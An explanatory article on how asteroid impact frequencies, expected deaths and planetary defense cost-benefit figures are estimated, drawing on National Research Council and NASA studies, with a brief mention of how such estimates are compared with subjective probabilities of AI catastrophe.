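# Asteroid impact probabilities, planetary defense spending and the comparison with AI risk

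## The hazard, the law and the terms of the calculation

Planetary defense means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and preparing to deflect them or move people out of their way. In the United States, NASA is responsible for it. Part of the case for funding it is a calculation of how often impacts happen, how many people they would kill, and what it costs to prevent those deaths. The standard public statement of the figures is *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report that Congress requested from the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. Its committee found no significant loss of human life to impacts in historical times, so the calculation depends on craters, telescope surveys and computer models, with no casualty records to check it against.

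### Near-Earth objects and what they would do

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's orbit. *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the title of the U.S. Code that covers NASA, defines close as a perihelion (the orbit's closest point to the Sun) of less than 1.3 times Earth's average distance from the Sun. Such an orbit comes within about 45 million km of Earth's, according to *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* (Todd, 2026). Only about a fifth of NEOs have orbits that pass within 7.5 million km of Earth, and astronomers class those as potentially hazardous.

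Astronomers found the first near-Earth asteroid, Eros, in 1898. They knew of about a thousand at the start of this century and 30,000 by 2022, and NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* put the total at 39,123.

What an impact does depends mainly on size. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so an object ten times as wide carries about a thousand times the energy at the same speed. Large objects are also much rarer than small ones. The National Research Council set out both relations in one table, using a 2006 NASA study and newer population estimates by the astronomer Alan Harris:

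| Diameter | Approximate average interval (years) | Approximate energy (megatons of TNT) | Scale of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 200 | 1 | Explosion in the air |
| 50 m | 2,000 | 10 | Local |
| 140 m | 30,000 | 300 | Regional |
| 300 m | 100,000 | 2,000 | Continental |
| 600 m | 200,000 | 20,000 | Just short of a global catastrophe |
| 1 km | 700,000 | 100,000 | Global catastrophe possible |
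| 5 km | 30 million | 10 million | Global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million | 100 million | Mass extinction |

The intervals are long-run averages for objects of roughly the stated size or larger. Astronomers derive them from surveys and orbital models, and the National Research Council gave their uncertainty as about a factor of two.

A stony object 50 metres across would probably explode in the air and cause damage through its blast. In June 1908, such an explosion near the Tunguska river in Siberia flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Over New York City, an airburst of that size might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Iron objects hold together better. About 50,000 years ago, an iron-nickel body some 40 metres across reached the ground in Arizona and left a crater 1.2 km wide. The frequency of events like Tunguska is still uncertain. The older estimate of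 its energy, 10 to 20 megatons, implies one such event about every 2,000 years. Later modelling suggests that 3 to 5 megatons could have done the same damage. In that case, a smaller and more common type of object would have been enough, and the interval would fall to a few hundred years. The National Research Council stressed that this result was preliminary.

A 140-metre asteroid would release about thirty times the energy of the 50-metre object, enough to devastate a region. NASA considers objects this size and larger the greatest concern and directs its search at them. Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 metres across, would cause serious regional damage wherever it fell and might briefly affect the global climate.

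The harm from an impact may become global when the object is around 1 km across. David Morrison, a NASA scientist, told a House subcommittee in 2002 that an object of about this size could throw enough dust into the stratosphere to disturb the climate worldwide. His testimony appears in *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), the House Committee on Science's report on the bill of that name. Most of the deaths would occur far from the crater, from fire, cold and the collapse of agriculture. The global catastrophe threshold is the size above which analysts assume that an impact would kill a large share of humanity in this way. Nobody has measured this threshold, and estimates differ. Modelling from 1997 pointed to 2 to 3 km, while a NASA study team in 2003 assumed 1.5 km to be cautious. The National Research Council added that there may be no sharp threshold, because the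 effects probably depend on where the object lands and in what season.

An object about 10 km across struck near the Yucatán peninsula some 65 million years ago and very likely caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. The impact may have started fires around the world and cooled the planet for a year or more, and perhaps 30 percent of marine animal genera disappeared.

### The two mandates

The 1998 goal, known as the Spaceguard Survey, was to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects of 1 km or more within ten years. Its legal standing is less clear than the usual term "mandate" suggests. The National Research Council wrote that Congress established the goal. But *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (Chapman 1998), a statement to a House subcommittee, traced it to a scientific working group's June 1995 report and described it as one that NASA had recently adopted. The House Committee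 on Science likewise referred in 2005 to NASA's "current goal". NASA reached the target late. Survey completeness, the percentage of the estimated population that astronomers have found, stood at nearly 85 percent in the 2010 report, after the deadline had passed. By December 2025 NASA counted 873 asteroids larger than 1 km and estimated that about 50 remained to be found, which puts completeness near 95 percent.

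Congress set the later goal in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which became law on December 30, 2005. The act directs NASA to detect, track, catalogue and characterize near-Earth objects of 140 metres or more, with a goal of 90 percent completion within fifteen years, by the end of 2020. The House committee's version of the bill covered objects down to 100 metres. In 2022 Congress recorded in the U.S. Code that NASA had not met the goal. NASA's count for December 2025 was 11,343 objects found and about 14,000 still to find, which means roughly 45 percent had been found. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, put the share found at about 40 percent in February 2026.

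NASA expects NEO Surveyor to find much of the remainder. The space telescope will detect the heat of asteroids that are too dark or too close to the Sun for ground-based telescopes to see. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gave September 2027 as the planned launch date, and the spacecraft was still in development in late October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

Both goals are percentages of a total that nobody has counted. The 2005 Act accordingly defines completion relative to "statistically predicted populations" of near-Earth objects. Whether NASA has complied with the law therefore depends partly on an estimate of how many objects its telescopes have missed.

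### The calculation in one line

Cost-benefit analysis compares a programme's cost with the money value of the harm it is expected to prevent. For asteroids, the comparison fits on one line:

> impacts per year × deaths per impact × value per death prevented × share of deaths prevented, against cost per year

By this test, the programme is worth funding if the product on the left is larger than the cost. Objects of different sizes have different impact frequencies and death tolls, so an analyst calculates the product for each size and adds the results.

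The impact frequency is the number of impacts per year, the inverse of the interval in the table. One impact every 2,000 years is a frequency of 0.0005 per year.

Deaths per impact is an average over all the places where an object might land, most of them ocean or thinly populated land. Multiplying this average by the impact frequency for each size and adding the results gives expected annual deaths. This is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using invented death tolls, that a 140-metre object kills 30,000 people on average and a 1 km object kills 700 million. At the intervals in the table, the smaller object accounts for one expected death a year and the larger for a thousand, although the larger strikes far less often. The National Research Council noted that the actual toll would be zero in most years and enormous in an extremely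 small number of them. The expected value is therefore not a forecast for any particular year. The Council also warned of a "zero times infinity" problem, in which a probability close to zero is multiplied by an almost incalculable loss. A modest error in either number can then change the product greatly.

The value per death prevented is the value of a statistical life, the sum that a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. It is not a price on any identified person. Economists infer it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The measure leaves out a good deal, including losses that the National Research Council described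 as very hard to value, such as religious, historical and ecological sites and the worth of whole cities and nations.

The share of deaths prevented depends on whether astronomers find the object early enough, governments act on the warning, and the chosen method works. A survey can show that the objects it finds are harmless and can give people time to evacuate, but it cannot deflect an asteroid. The main methods of deflection are a kinetic impactor (a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's orbit by hitting it) and, as a last resort, a nuclear explosion. In 2010, the National Research Council saw no feasible defense against objects more than a few kilometres across. NASA's DART spacecraft showed that a kinetic impactor can work when it shifted the path of a small asteroid moon, Dimorphos, in 2022, but The Washington Times reported in 2026 that no means of deflection was ready for use.

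Cost covers telescopes, spacecraft, staff and government spending on preparing to deflect an asteroid. The US search cost about $4 million a year when the 2010 report appeared.

If each death is valued at $10 million and a programme prevents half the deaths, the invented death tolls above make protection worth up to $5 billion a year against the 1 km object and $5 million a year against the 140-metre object. Almost all of the difference comes from deaths per impact, the factor that depends most on assumption. The calculation also does not settle how much a country should spend, a question that the National Research Council held needs a political answer, not a scientific one.

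### Frequency, theory and belief

Three kinds of number go by the name of probability, and people who argue about catastrophic risk often slide from one to another.

A frequency is the number of events divided by the time, or the number of trials, in which they occurred. Estimates of annual deaths from earthquakes or road accidents are frequencies projected from past records. A frequency can be converted into a probability if events occur independently and at a steady rate. With an average interval of T years, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−t/T). For objects of 50 metres or more, the table's interval of 2,000 years implies a chance of about 4.9 percent in a century. The chance is about 0.33 percent for objects of 140 metres or more and 0.014 percent, or 1 in 7,000, for those of 1 km or more. On these assumptions, a long period without an impact does not make one more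 likely in the following year.

People can calculate a probability from a theory without any record of the event itself. In December 2004 astronomers calculated that Apophis had a non-negligible chance of hitting Earth in 2029. They used measurements of its position, estimates of the errors in those measurements, and the laws of motion to work out which orbits fitted the data and how much of that range ended in a collision. Further observations narrowed the range and ruled out an impact in 2029. As the National Research Council explained, an asteroid on a fixed path will either hit or miss, so the probability describes the limits of what observers know. People have reason to trust such a number because astronomers have tested the same mechanics on many other bodies. The impact frequencies in the table combine the number of objects, taken from surveys, with the rate at which objects on such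 orbits collide with Earth, calculated from orbital mechanics.

A subjective probability is a measure of how strongly a person believes something, whether or not a frequency supports it. In betting terms, someone who gives an event a 10 percent probability regards $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A reader cannot tell from the figure alone whether the belief rests on long study or on very little. A forecaster with a long record can be checked, since about one in ten of the events she put at 10 percent should have occurred, but a single forecast about something that has never happened cannot be checked this way. The asteroid calculation also includes subjective beliefs, most plainly in the 1.5 km threshold, which the 2003 study team chose out of caution because the model results were inconclusive.

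Asteroid spending comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because it is an example of catastrophe policy based on quantitative estimates. Critics of researchers' probabilities for an AI catastrophe ask for estimates of the same kind. They object that the existing AI estimates are subjective and supported by neither a record of past cases nor a tested theory.

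## How the frequency of impacts is estimated

Impacts large enough to kill people are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. Instead, astronomers estimate how many near-Earth objects of each size exist, calculate how often an average one would hit Earth, and multiply the two numbers. They then check the result against fireballs and craters.

### Counting asteroids that nobody has found

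Estimates of impact frequency start with surveys such as the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, which photographs the sky repeatedly and looks for points of light that move. Whether it detects a particular asteroid depends on the asteroid's size, distance, reflectivity and position relative to the Sun. A catalogue therefore overrepresents large, bright asteroids on orbits that make them easy to observe.

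One way to correct for this is to measure how often a survey detects asteroids that are already catalogued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey detects 200 asteroids of a certain size in a year without aiming at any of them, and that 90 are already in the catalogue. Astronomers then probably know about 45 percent of all such asteroids, and a catalogue of 10,000 implies a total of roughly 22,000. This estimate would be exact only if every asteroid were equally easy to detect. In *Report of the Near-Earth Object Science Definition Team*, a study for NASA, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) corrected for differences in detectability using simulated surveys of an artificial population of known size. The method works only in the middle of the size range, because surveys now find almost no new objects above 1 km and almost never re-detect objects smaller than about 55 metres. The team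 extrapolated below that size.

Another method starts by modelling how asteroids reach orbits near Earth's. Most near-Earth objects are fragments of collisions in the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter. Sunlight heats a fragment, and the heat it gives off pushes it very slightly. Over millions of years, the fragment can drift into a region where the planets' gravity stretches its orbit until it comes near Earth's. Nesvorný and colleagues, in *NEOMOD* (2023), simulated these routes with 100,000 asteroids for each source region in the belt. To calculate the chance that the Catalina survey would have detected an object of a given orbit and brightness, they also placed 10,000 test objects in each of 18,480 classes of orbit and checked them against nearly 250,000 of the survey's fields of view. They then adjusted the modelled population until its simulated detections matched the real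 ones.

Both methods count asteroids by brightness, and converting brightness into size adds another error. Astronomers use the formula

> diameter = (1,329 km ÷ √albedo) × 10^(−H/5)

where albedo measures how reflective the surface is and H is the absolute magnitude, a standardized brightness that is higher for fainter objects. An asteroid with H = 22 and an albedo of 0.14 is about 140 metres across, which is why surveys often treat H = 22 as the 140-metre limit. At an albedo of 0.05 the same brightness means about 240 metres, and at 0.30 it means just under 100. The darker object has some fifteen times the volume of the brighter one. Infrared telescopes reduce the problem because they detect an asteroid's heat, which depends much more on its size than on its albedo, but they have measured far fewer objects.

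Rounding can change the estimated number of asteroids. Analysts had estimated 990 objects larger than 1 km, and Stokes and colleagues lowered the figure to 934 using the same discoveries. The international catalogue rounds absolute magnitude (H) to one decimal place, and the earlier analysis had set the boundaries between its size classes in a way that counted too many objects. The correction raised the estimated completeness of the survey from 89 to 94 percent.

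### From a count to impacts per year

The other factor is the mean collision probability, the chance per year that an average near-Earth object hits Earth. Astronomers calculate it with Ernst Öpik's method, which gives the probability for an orbit of a given size, shape and tilt. The method allows for Earth's gravity, which pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. This enlarges the target by a factor of 1 + (11.2/v)², where v is the object's approach speed in kilometres per second and 11.2 is Earth's escape velocity in the same units. The effective target is about 30 percent larger than Earth's disc for an object approaching at 20 km/s, and six times as large at 5 km/s.

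Stokes and colleagues averaged the collision probability over 100,000 simulated orbits and obtained 1.66 × 10⁻⁹ per object per year, or one impact per object every 600 million years. Individual objects differ greatly from this average. Granvik and colleagues report in *Debiased orbit and absolute-magnitude distributions for near-Earth objects* (2018) that about 39 percent of near-Earth objects are Amors, whose orbits currently lie wholly outside Earth's. Astronomers class a fifth of near-Earth objects as potentially hazardous, and these have an average collision probability about five times that of the whole population. An analyst can therefore multiply the number of all objects by the lower probability, or the number of hazardous objects by the higher one, and get the same impact frequency.

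The National Research Council put the number of objects above 1 km at about 940 and took a collision probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ from NASA's 2003 study:

> 940 objects × 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ impacts per object per year ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ impacts per year

That is one impact in about 665,000 years, which rounds to the 700,000 in the Council's table. The chance of at least one impact in a century is 1 − e^(−0.00015), or about 1 in 6,600. Multiplying the rate by the time gives nearly the same answer as the exponential formula for events this rare, but not for the more frequent impacts of small objects. The figures below come from the same calculation, using Stokes and colleagues' population estimates and their collision probability of 1.66 × 10⁻⁹.

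| Diameter at least | Estimated number | Average interval (years) | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5.2 million | 115 | 58% |
| 50 m | 230,000 | 2,600 | 3.7% |
| 100 m | 37,400 | 16,000 | 0.62% |
| 200 m | 12,200 | 49,000 | 0.20% |
| 500 m | 3,210 | 190,000 | 0.053% |
| 1 km | 934 | 645,000 | 0.016% |

The number of objects rises so steeply at small sizes that even a slightly imprecise diameter matters. The summary of the 2017 report gives half a million objects above 50 metres and one impact in a thousand years, but the report's detailed table gives half a million as the number above 40 metres.

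These are long-run rates for the whole population. The chance for the coming century is lower, because astronomers have tracked the large objects they have found and ruled out an impact by any of them in that time. If about 50 objects above 1 km remain to be found, as NASA estimates, the same collision probability gives a roughly 1 in 120,000 chance that one of them hits Earth within a hundred years.

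### Checks against fireballs and craters

Small asteroids hit Earth often enough for people to count the impacts. Satellites record the flashes when they explode in the atmosphere, and instruments on the ground pick up infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. At the 2017 collision probability, the estimated 600 million objects larger than about 3 metres should produce one impact a year. Stokes and colleagues found that the predicted rate fits the observed fireballs fairly closely. The predicted speeds also fit the observations. In their model, half the objects that hit Earth do so at about 17 km/s or less, and observed fireballs from objects about a metre wide are, if anything, slightly slower.

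The check is useful but not completely independent of the models. Observers measure a fireball's energy and have to infer the object's size from it. For their comparison, Granvik and colleagues assumed a sphere with a density of 3,000 kg per cubic metre, a speed of 20.3 km/s and an albedo of 0.14. Earlier population estimates had also used the fireball rate to fix the lower end of the curve, which partly explains the agreement there. The good match at 3 metres also does not establish how many objects there are at 140 metres.

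Craters record larger impacts, but water and the movement of tectonic plates have erased most of those on Earth. The National Research Council counted just over 170 established craters on the planet. The Moon has kept far more. Scientists have shown by dating lunar rocks that impacts were much more frequent in the first 700 million years of the solar system than they have been since.

Crater ages also show how much the impact rate may change over time. Models of asteroids escaping from the main belt suggest that the near-Earth population has stayed roughly steady for billions of years, varying by a factor of two or three. Stokes and colleagues cited studies of lunar and terrestrial craters in which impacts by kilometre-sized asteroids were two to three times as frequent over the past 300 million years as over the 700 million before, perhaps because particular asteroids broke up in the belt.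 A crater record averaged over such long periods can therefore confirm today's census only to within a factor of about two or three. That is enough to reveal a hundredfold error, but not to distinguish between estimates of 830 and 940 large asteroids.

### Where the estimates have moved

NASA's studies of 2003 and 2006 assumed that the number of objects follows a single smooth curve from 1 km down to the small bodies seen as fireballs. Alan Harris's corrected counts, which the National Research Council used, fell below that curve at intermediate sizes, which lowered the estimated impact frequency for objects between about 50 and 500 metres by a factor of two to three. An earlier analysis of data from the Spacewatch survey had also suggested lower counts. The numbers of small, fresh craters on the Moon and Mars are broadly consistent with them, and provide evidence at sizes where few impacts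 on Earth have left a trace.

Scientists disagree about whether events like Tunguska happen every 2,000 years or every few hundred, mainly because they disagree about how large an object it takes to flatten that much forest. They first estimated the explosion's energy by comparing it with a nuclear bomb, which releases its energy at one point. In simulations by Mark Boslough and David Crawford, an asteroid releases its energy along its path and drives the hot air downwards, so a smaller asteroid does the same damage.

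The population estimates have changed since then. Based on the 2017 counts, an object able to release 3 to 5 megatons arrives roughly every 1,500 to 2,600 years, and one able to release 10 to 20 megatons every 5,000 to 10,000 years. The assumed energy still changes the interval by about a factor of four, but neither energy range now gives an interval of a few hundred years. The 1908 event is only weak evidence for the shorter intervals, since a single event could have come sooner than average.

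On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The event revived discussion of whether surveys should look for objects below 140 metres, and NASA set up the 2017 study team partly in response. It was less useful for determining how often such events occur. According to the 2017 counts, an object at least 20 metres across should reach Earth about once in 115 years, so Chelyabinsk was unsurprising. But surveys had found fewer than one in a thousand objects of that size, and their total number was extrapolated.

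A newer population model gives much lower numbers at this end of the range. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimated about 6.5 million objects above 10 metres, whereas the artificial population that the 2017 team built for its simulations contains about 39 million. The NEOMOD 3 size distribution implies around a million objects above 20 metres. If the usual collision probability holds for objects this small, an event like Chelyabinsk happens about once in 600 years, with a 15 percent chance in any century. We cannot tell from one event which estimate is right, because a single impact in a hundred years is statistically compatible with any average interval from about 18 to 4,000 years. For objects of this size, the growing record of fireballs is better evidence than the telescope census because it does not depend on estimating how many objects the telescopes have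 missed.

### The newest figures

For larger objects, Nesvorný and colleagues estimated that there are 830 ± 60 larger than 1 km and 20,000 ± 2,000 larger than 140 metres. They took the brightness distribution from more than 15,000 objects that the Catalina survey detected between 2013 and 2022, and the albedo distribution from 428 objects that NASA's WISE infrared telescope observed in 2010.

The stated margins do not cover every source of error. In 2011 Amy Mainzer and colleagues estimated the number of objects above 1 km at 981 ± 19, a range that does not overlap with the new one. Stokes and colleagues had already warned against trusting small error bars on this number, because a slight change in the assumed albedos moves it by more than 10 percent. Revisions to the catalogue's brightness values also removed 49 known objects from the class that astronomers treat as larger than 1 km between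 October 2022 and March 2023, and the ± 60 does not include this source of error. NASA's count of such objects had reached 873 by December 2025, which is above the model's central estimate of how many exist but within its margin. Different conversions from brightness to size could explain the excess.

Survey completeness at 140 metres is uncertain because the total number of asteroids is. The figure of roughly 45 percent for December 2025 uses NASA's estimate of the total. If the total is 20,000, the same 11,343 discoveries amount to 57 percent. To reach the 90 percent that Congress asked for, astronomers would have to find about 11,500 more objects if NASA's estimate is right, or about 6,700 more if the total is 20,000. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) collected estimates of 38, 47 and 55 percent for mid-2023. The 47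 percent came from a graph in the paper on *NEOMOD*'s second version, though Nesvorný and colleagues themselves cite about 35 percent from that paper for objects of the same brightness. Surveys have probably found between two fifths and three fifths of these asteroids.

Nugent and colleagues also calculated a new impact frequency for objects above 140 metres, without relying on Öpik's method. They generated five million simulated near-Earth objects from *NEOMOD*'s second version and had NASA's Horizons service compute each one's path over 150 years. Three hit Earth. Dividing three by five million objects and 150 years gives a collision probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per object per year. They multiplied this by an estimated population of 22,800:

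> 22,800 objects × 4 × 10⁻⁹ impacts per object per year ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts per year

This means one impact in about 11,000 years and a chance of 0.9 percent per century. Two other recent estimates, from 2021 and 2024, are both 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or one impact in 25,000 years and 0.4 percent per century. The population estimates are similar, so the difference comes almost entirely from the collision probability, which in the 2025 study depends on three simulated hits. Nugent and colleagues noted that two hits would have given 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ and four would have given 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the true collision probability were 1.66 × 10⁻⁹, as in the 2017 study, a simulation of this length would produce 1.2 hits on average, and three or more about 13 percent of the time. The 2025 figure is therefore weak evidence for a higher rate, and the lower rate remains better supported.

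The same paper lists estimates going back to 1941. They range from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of fifty, and those published since 2018 still differ by a factor of about nine. Öpik's 1958 estimate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for objects above 130 metres is close to the recent values, although astronomers then knew very few near-Earth asteroids. Nugent and colleagues concluded that the asteroids still to be found probably follow orbits like those of the known ones, since a large hidden group would have had to escape every survey so far. If such a group existed, estimates should also have shifted as surveys improved, but they show no steady trend.

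### What the census covers poorly

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun and spend nearly all of that time too far away for telescopes to detect them. Astronomers cannot catalogue them as they do asteroids, so they estimate their impact frequency by comparing how often they and near-Earth objects pass close to Earth. Stokes and colleagues counted approaches within a tenth of the Earth–Sun distance between 1900 and mid-2016. They found 649 by near-Earth objects of about 0.9 km or more and two by long-period comets, both in 1983, so the comets' approaches were about 0.3 percent as frequent.

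A ratio based on two comets could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The comets strike at about 55 km/s, so one would release about 30 percent more energy than an asteroid of the same size, even though comets are less dense. The team estimated that these comets account for about 1 percent of the total risk. Short-period comets, which return within 200 years, add less than 3 percent, and surveys can find and track most of them much as they do asteroids.

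A long-period comet would also give little warning. Astronomers rarely discover one beyond the orbit of Jupiter, and from there it reaches Earth's orbit in about nine months. Jets of gas push it off its predicted course in ways that are hard to model. Paul Chodas, an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, simulated what observers would have known if comet Hyakutake, discovered in 1996, had been heading for Earth. The calculated probability of impact would not have reached 50 percent until the last 20 days before impact. For the larger comet Hale-Bopp, which astronomers had found much earlier in its approach, the probability would not have reached that level until the last three months.

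By early 2025, astronomers had identified only two objects from outside the solar system, too few to support a useful estimate of how often such objects hit Earth.

Comets make up a growing share of the remaining risk as surveys find asteroids and rule out impacts by them. The National Research Council expected that long-period comets may account for most of the impact threat still unknown once astronomers have found 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres.

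## From impact frequency to expected deaths

Analysts take deaths per impact from a fatality curve, which gives an average death toll for each size of object. *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (Boslough, 2019) traces the curve to a 1994 paper by Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who joined two very different estimates. For smaller objects, they scaled the known blast effects of nuclear weapons. Above an assumed threshold of about 1.5 km, they used a rough estimate of the fraction of humanity that a worldwide climate disaster would kill.

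### Blast and where people live

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) contains a detailed version of the calculation. The study team began with published estimates of the radius of destruction around an impact, which is about 30 km for an object 100 metres across. A circle of that size covers 5.7 millionths of Earth's surface. If the world's 6 billion people lived evenly spread over the globe, and everyone inside the circle died, the average impact would kill about 34,000. The team expected an object of roughly this size, between 89 and 112 metres, about once in 4,800 years:

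> 34,000 deaths per impact × 0.00021 impacts per year ≈ 7 deaths per year

Across asteroids of all sizes, blast causes an expected 61 deaths a year, with a range of 35 to 106. The range is fairly narrow because nuclear tests have shown how blast damage grows with energy.

Assuming that people are spread evenly over the globe gives the right long-run average but doesn't show how much the number of deaths would vary with the impact's location. The team therefore used a global population map with cells about 9 km wide at the equator and simulated an impact of each size on every cell. About 75 percent of the impacts killed nobody, because they landed in the ocean or on uninhabited land. The National Research Council called this a Monte Carlo analysis, a term that usually means running a simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs.

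In these results, an impact that kills anyone happens about once in 1,500 years. One that kills more than 10,000 people happens once in 3,400 years, and one that kills more than a million happens once in 70,000 years. Objects between about 70 and 200 metres cause most of the events with more than 10,000 deaths. Larger objects destroy a wider area, but smaller ones hit Earth so much more often that they have more chances to strike a city.

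### Tsunamis

An impact in the ocean could kill people on distant coasts. For the 2003 study, Steven Chesley and Steven Ward modelled the waves and estimated that an average of 182 people a year would be living within their reach, with a range of 59 to 379. Most of those people could leave in time with a warning, and NASA's team suggested that perhaps 10 percent would die. The team still added the full number to its total, as a stand-in for property damage. The National Research Council later found that the team had used different tsunami death tolls in different parts of the calculation.

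Scientists also disagree about the waves. A 1968 report based on nuclear explosions concluded that waves from a large blast would probably break on the continental shelf, far from shore. Jay Melosh, an impact specialist, argued in 2003 that waves from an asteroid would do the same and cause very little damage. Later simulations confirmed that the waves break offshore, but some water still reaches the coast, and not every coast has a shelf. Morrison (2005) pointed out in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* that no one has observed an impact tsunami that could settle the question. When Alan Harris revised the fatality curve for the National Research Council, he lowered the estimate of tsunami deaths, but the Council cautioned that the reduction might not be justified.

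Newer work supports the lower figures. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, Rumpf simulated 50,000 objects of up to 400 metres and found that the average impact on land was about ten times as dangerous as a similar one in water. *Asteroid Impact Effects And Their Immediate Hazards For Human Populations* (2017) explains that tsunamis play a small role because the depth of the sea limits the wave's initial height and the wave loses height as it travels. Heat and blast caused most of the losses in the same simulations. NASA (2026), in a briefing for a planetary defense exercise, also called blast the main hazard at most sizes, although a very large object or one landing near a populated coast could cause serious flooding.

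### The threshold and the death toll above it

Modelling by Brian Toon and colleagues in 1997 pointed to a global catastrophe threshold of 2 to 3 km. They estimated that global effects might begin at 100,000 megatons, the energy of an object slightly over 1 km across. A million megatons, from an object about 2.5 km across, would put a substantial part of the world's population at risk, and ten million megatons, from an object about 5 km across, would endanger most of it.

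NASA's team turned these descriptions into percentages. It assumed that an object of about 1.6 km would kill 10 percent of humanity and added 10 percentage points for each doubling of mass, which gives 90 percent at 10 km. The National Research Council's curve is similar, rising from 10 percent of humanity at 1.5 km to everyone above 10 km. NASA's team chose its percentages to fit Toon's steps rather than deriving them from crop losses or food stocks. An object 1.6 km across would kill about 4 million people on average by blast alone, but 600 million with the assumed climate effects.

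Suppose that an impact every 700,000 years, the interval for 1 km objects in the Council's table, kills a tenth of the 6.8 billion people alive around 2010:

> 680 million deaths ÷ 700,000 years ≈ 970 deaths per year

The result depends heavily on the size at which such a death toll begins. NASA's 2003 report gives the number of near-Earth asteroids larger than a diameter D, in kilometres, as

> N = 942 × D^(−2.354)

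Multiplying N by the collision probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per object per year gives the impact frequency. If every impact above the threshold kills the same 680 million people, the averages are as follows:

| Assumed threshold | Asteroids above it | Average interval (years) | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 942 | 660,000 | 1,020 |
| 1.5 km | 363 | 1.7 million | 390 |
| 2 km | 184 | 3.4 million | 200 |
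| 3 km | 71 | 8.8 million | 77 |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3 km cuts the average to a fifth of its previous value, although the asteroids and their orbits are the same.

The table understates the totals because larger objects would kill more than a tenth of humanity. NASA's team allowed for this and estimated an average of 1,011 deaths a year from global effects. The average rose to 3,065 when the team shifted its curve of deaths by object size so that 10 percent of humanity dies at 1 km, and fell to 322 when the curve started at 2.5 km. These results differ by a factor of almost ten. Starting the same curve at about 3.2 km would give roughly 180. By comparison, the team's estimates of the number of small asteroids were within about a factor of two of other groups' estimates. Nearly 60 percent of the 1,011 deaths come from objects between 1.4 and 2.8 km, the sizes at which scientists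 are least sure that an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

Expected deaths also depend on the assumed toll of an impact. Chapman and Morrison also placed the threshold at about 1.5 km, but they assumed that an impact of that size would kill at least a quarter of humanity, and they estimated an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Their figure also differs from NASA's partly because astronomers in the 1990s believed there were about twice as many large asteroids.

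Global effects account for the most expected deaths across NASA's whole range. Even with the lowest assumptions for every hazard, they cause 322 deaths a year, compared with 35 from blast and 59 people affected by tsunamis. So searching for the largest asteroids first was a sound choice, even if the threshold was wrong by a kilometre.

### From more than 1,000 deaths a year to 91

The National Research Council put expected deaths from asteroid impacts at more than 1,000 a year on average before the Spaceguard Survey, and at 91 a year once astronomers had found 85 percent of the objects larger than 1 km. The lower figure is the residual risk, which is the expected harm from objects not yet found and excludes those found and shown to be harmless.

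Finding an asteroid changes the estimated risk of an impact but not the asteroid's orbit. Analysts treat an asteroid with an unknown orbit as a random member of the population, with a chance of about 1.6 in a billion of hitting Earth in any year. Once astronomers have tracked it and ruled out an impact for the next century, its contribution to the risk over that time drops to practically zero. The Council compared this to looking both ways before crossing a street, which has no effect on the traffic. Boslough calls the estimated risk the assessed risk because it depends on what people know. A discovery could also raise the assessed risk, since an asteroid found to be on a collision course would go from about a billionth a year to near certainty of impact on a known date.

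The risk fell by more than 85 percent partly because the largest asteroids are both the deadliest and the easiest to find. NASA's team projected in 2003 that by 2008 surveys would still be missing a quarter of the objects around 1.6 km, but only 5 percent of those around 2.5 km and none above 3 km. Under the team's main assumptions, the surveys would reduce expected deaths from global effects from 1,011 to 88 a year.

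The residual figure is even more sensitive to the threshold than the original one. If global effects begin at 2.5 km, astronomers had already found nearly all the objects that could cause them, and the residual falls from 88 deaths a year to 3. If they begin at 1 km, it rises to 695. For all hazards together, the team projected 293 residual deaths a year, with a range of 81 to 1,105. Global effects made up 4 percent of the lowest figure and 63 percent of the highest. So the case for searching for smaller asteroids next, or for finishing the search for large ones, depended on a threshold nobody had measured.

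Some of the fall to 91 expected deaths a year came from changes in the model. The 2003 team had projected 293 for roughly the same stage of the survey. Harris then used lower counts of mid-sized asteroids and fewer tsunami deaths, although he also raised the estimated damage from objects that explode in the air. In NASA's projection, blast and tsunamis caused about 206 deaths a year. In the Council's figures, all objects smaller than 1 km accounted for only about half of the 91. Discoveries explain most of the fall from over 1,000, since large objects had accounted for most of the risk, but the figure of 91 also depends on a disputed judgment about tsunamis.

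### Asteroids beside other causes of death

The Council set the result beside estimates for other causes. It left out climate change, over the objection of one panel member.

| Cause | Expected deaths per year, worldwide |
|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 |
| Asteroids | 91 |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 |
| Malaria | 1,000,000 |
| Traffic accidents | 1,200,000 |
| Air pollution | 2,000,000 |
| HIV/AIDS | 2,100,000 |
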